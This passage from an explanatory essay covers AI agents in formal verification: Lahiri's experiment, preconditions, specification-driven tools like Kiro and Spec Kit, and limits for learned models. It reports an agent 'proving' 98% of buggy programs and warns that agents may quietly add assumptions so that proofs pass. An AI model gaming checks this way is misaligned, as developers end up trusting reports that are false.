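Better models may also become better at getting proofs accepted, whether or not the program is correct. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) gave an agent and a verifier 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones. The agent had to translate each program into a language the verifier accepts and then prove that it met a given specification. It "proved" 98% of both the correct and the buggy programs.

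Lahiri then split the work into stages, so that the agent translated each program without being shown what it would have to prove. The agent reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right. A language model asked directly for a verdict on every program was right 72% of the time. The stages made the agent's proofs much more trustworthy, but left more than a third of the programs without a verdict.

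### Vague words and unstated assumptions

Most of the remaining wrong verdicts in Lahiri's experiment came from preconditions, which the agent had to infer. People easily overlook preconditions. For example, a small function in the same paper adds 1 to every number in a list and returns the average, and its specification is that the result equals the ordinary average plus 1.

This can fail, even though it looks obviously true. For an empty list, the function divides by zero. Rounding can also make it fail. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 back to 10¹⁶, so for the list [10¹⁶, −10¹⁶] the function returns 0, while the specification requires 1. Lahiri rules out the rounding problem by allowing only exact fractions.

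Software has searched requirements for vague language since the 1990s, when NASA developed a program that counted phrases such as "as appropriate". A word list can flag "the system responds quickly", but not "the average plus 1", which is undefined for an empty list. Attempting a proof can expose the missing assumption, because the proof fails until somebody excludes the empty list. However, an agent might add whatever assumption makes the proof work, as with the natural number x, without anybody noticing.

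A second language model reviewing the specifications catches only some of these mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which models wrote specifications in the language Verus that left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. Language models that judged the specifications missed a quarter of the failures. A person can often do better by looking at examples, since a developer who can't read a formula can still see that [] is the wrong answer for [3, 1, 3].

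### Specifying before the agent writes code

In specification-driven development, a developer and a coding agent agree on a written specification before the agent writes the code. Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, both released in 2025, work this way. Kiro writes requirements in a fixed sentence pattern, such as "when a user submits an empty form, the system shall display an error". It then produces a design and a list of tasks for the agent.

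These specifications are mostly prose, so they don't support proofs as they stand. But developers now have a more immediate reason to write them, because an agent has to guess any requirement they leave out. Developers who write the code themselves can keep some of the requirements in their heads.

There is little evidence on how many people work this way. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) points to a large spike in Google searches for formal verification over two years and a steady supply of new specification languages. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) adds a growing number of startups and public enthusiasm from leading developers of coding tools. These are signs of interest, which the surveys of ordinary software projects also found long before AI could write proofs. They don't show how many teams maintain a specification after the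 first version of the code works.

### Optimists, sceptics and an old objection

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification mainstream. If proofs become much cheaper, people can verify much more software, and they will also need to, because they can't review all the code that AI writes. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. It doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense at first, since the proof checker rejects it and the AI has to try again.

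In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read it, discuss it and use it, and that nobody would do the same for long, dull proofs about programs. A reliable proof checker resolves much of this objection, since people no longer have to read the proofs. They still have to read the specification, however, because the checker can't evaluate it.

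Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, think the bottleneck has moved to checking models and specifications. They welcome AI for finding bugs and mention that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, got 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. But they object to proofs that rely on unchecked models and unreviewed specifications. Their employer benefits if customers believe that experts are still necessary, but the studies of generated specifications support their view.

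They also worry that a model written by AI may not match the code. This problem looks easier to solve than checking a model against a developer's intentions, because an agent can run the code, compare it with the model and correct the difference. Tolmach and Klaus report that TLA+ models written by frontier AI systems scored about 46% for agreement with the real code on one benchmark, and that Specula later scored 100% on five systems.

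Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but doesn't trust a system just because someone calls it verified. A bug can lie outside what the proof covered. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program needs to run. The proof about zlib could still be valid, because it assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

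### From code to learned models

All these proofs are about code, and machine-learning products contain plenty of it, so some of the benefits apply directly. The company with the pedestrian detector could have an agent prove that the library that decodes camera pictures never crashes, or that the brakes engage whenever the detector reports someone less than 15 metres ahead. An agent could also write the proof that D and S imply R, as researchers did for the car in a crosswind. None of this makes the detector's weights easier to verify, since solvers still struggle with large networks.

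The detector also gives an agent much less to work from. Specula's agents could read comments, bug reports and the history of a decision, but a network's weights contain no explanations. The nearest substitute is the dataset, but an agent that inferred requirements from it could copy the dataset's mistakes, as the ROAD-R team did with its rule about red and amber lights.

AI is more useful for less formal specifications. Given the requirement "detect pedestrians reliably", a language model could point out that it doesn't define "pedestrian" or specify a distance, and suggest a metric. It could write a data schema that rejects scans without a patient's age. For the refund agent, it could invent hundreds of customers, including some who try to persuade the agent to give them a free car. Yang and colleagues have already used a language model to draft some of their prompt requirements.

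Such drafts could remove much of the tedious work, and a team that currently documents nothing might accept a first version that takes five minutes. But the team still has to decide how many missed pedestrians are too many and which of the invented customers deserve a refund. It also shouldn't let one model write the agent's prompt, the test cases and the correct answers, since a single misunderstanding could affect all three.

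Tasks such as recognising a pedestrian may have no usable formula. An AI system could probably write a very long one that agrees with people on most pictures, but that formula would be, in effect, a second detector, and the company would have to check whether it was right.
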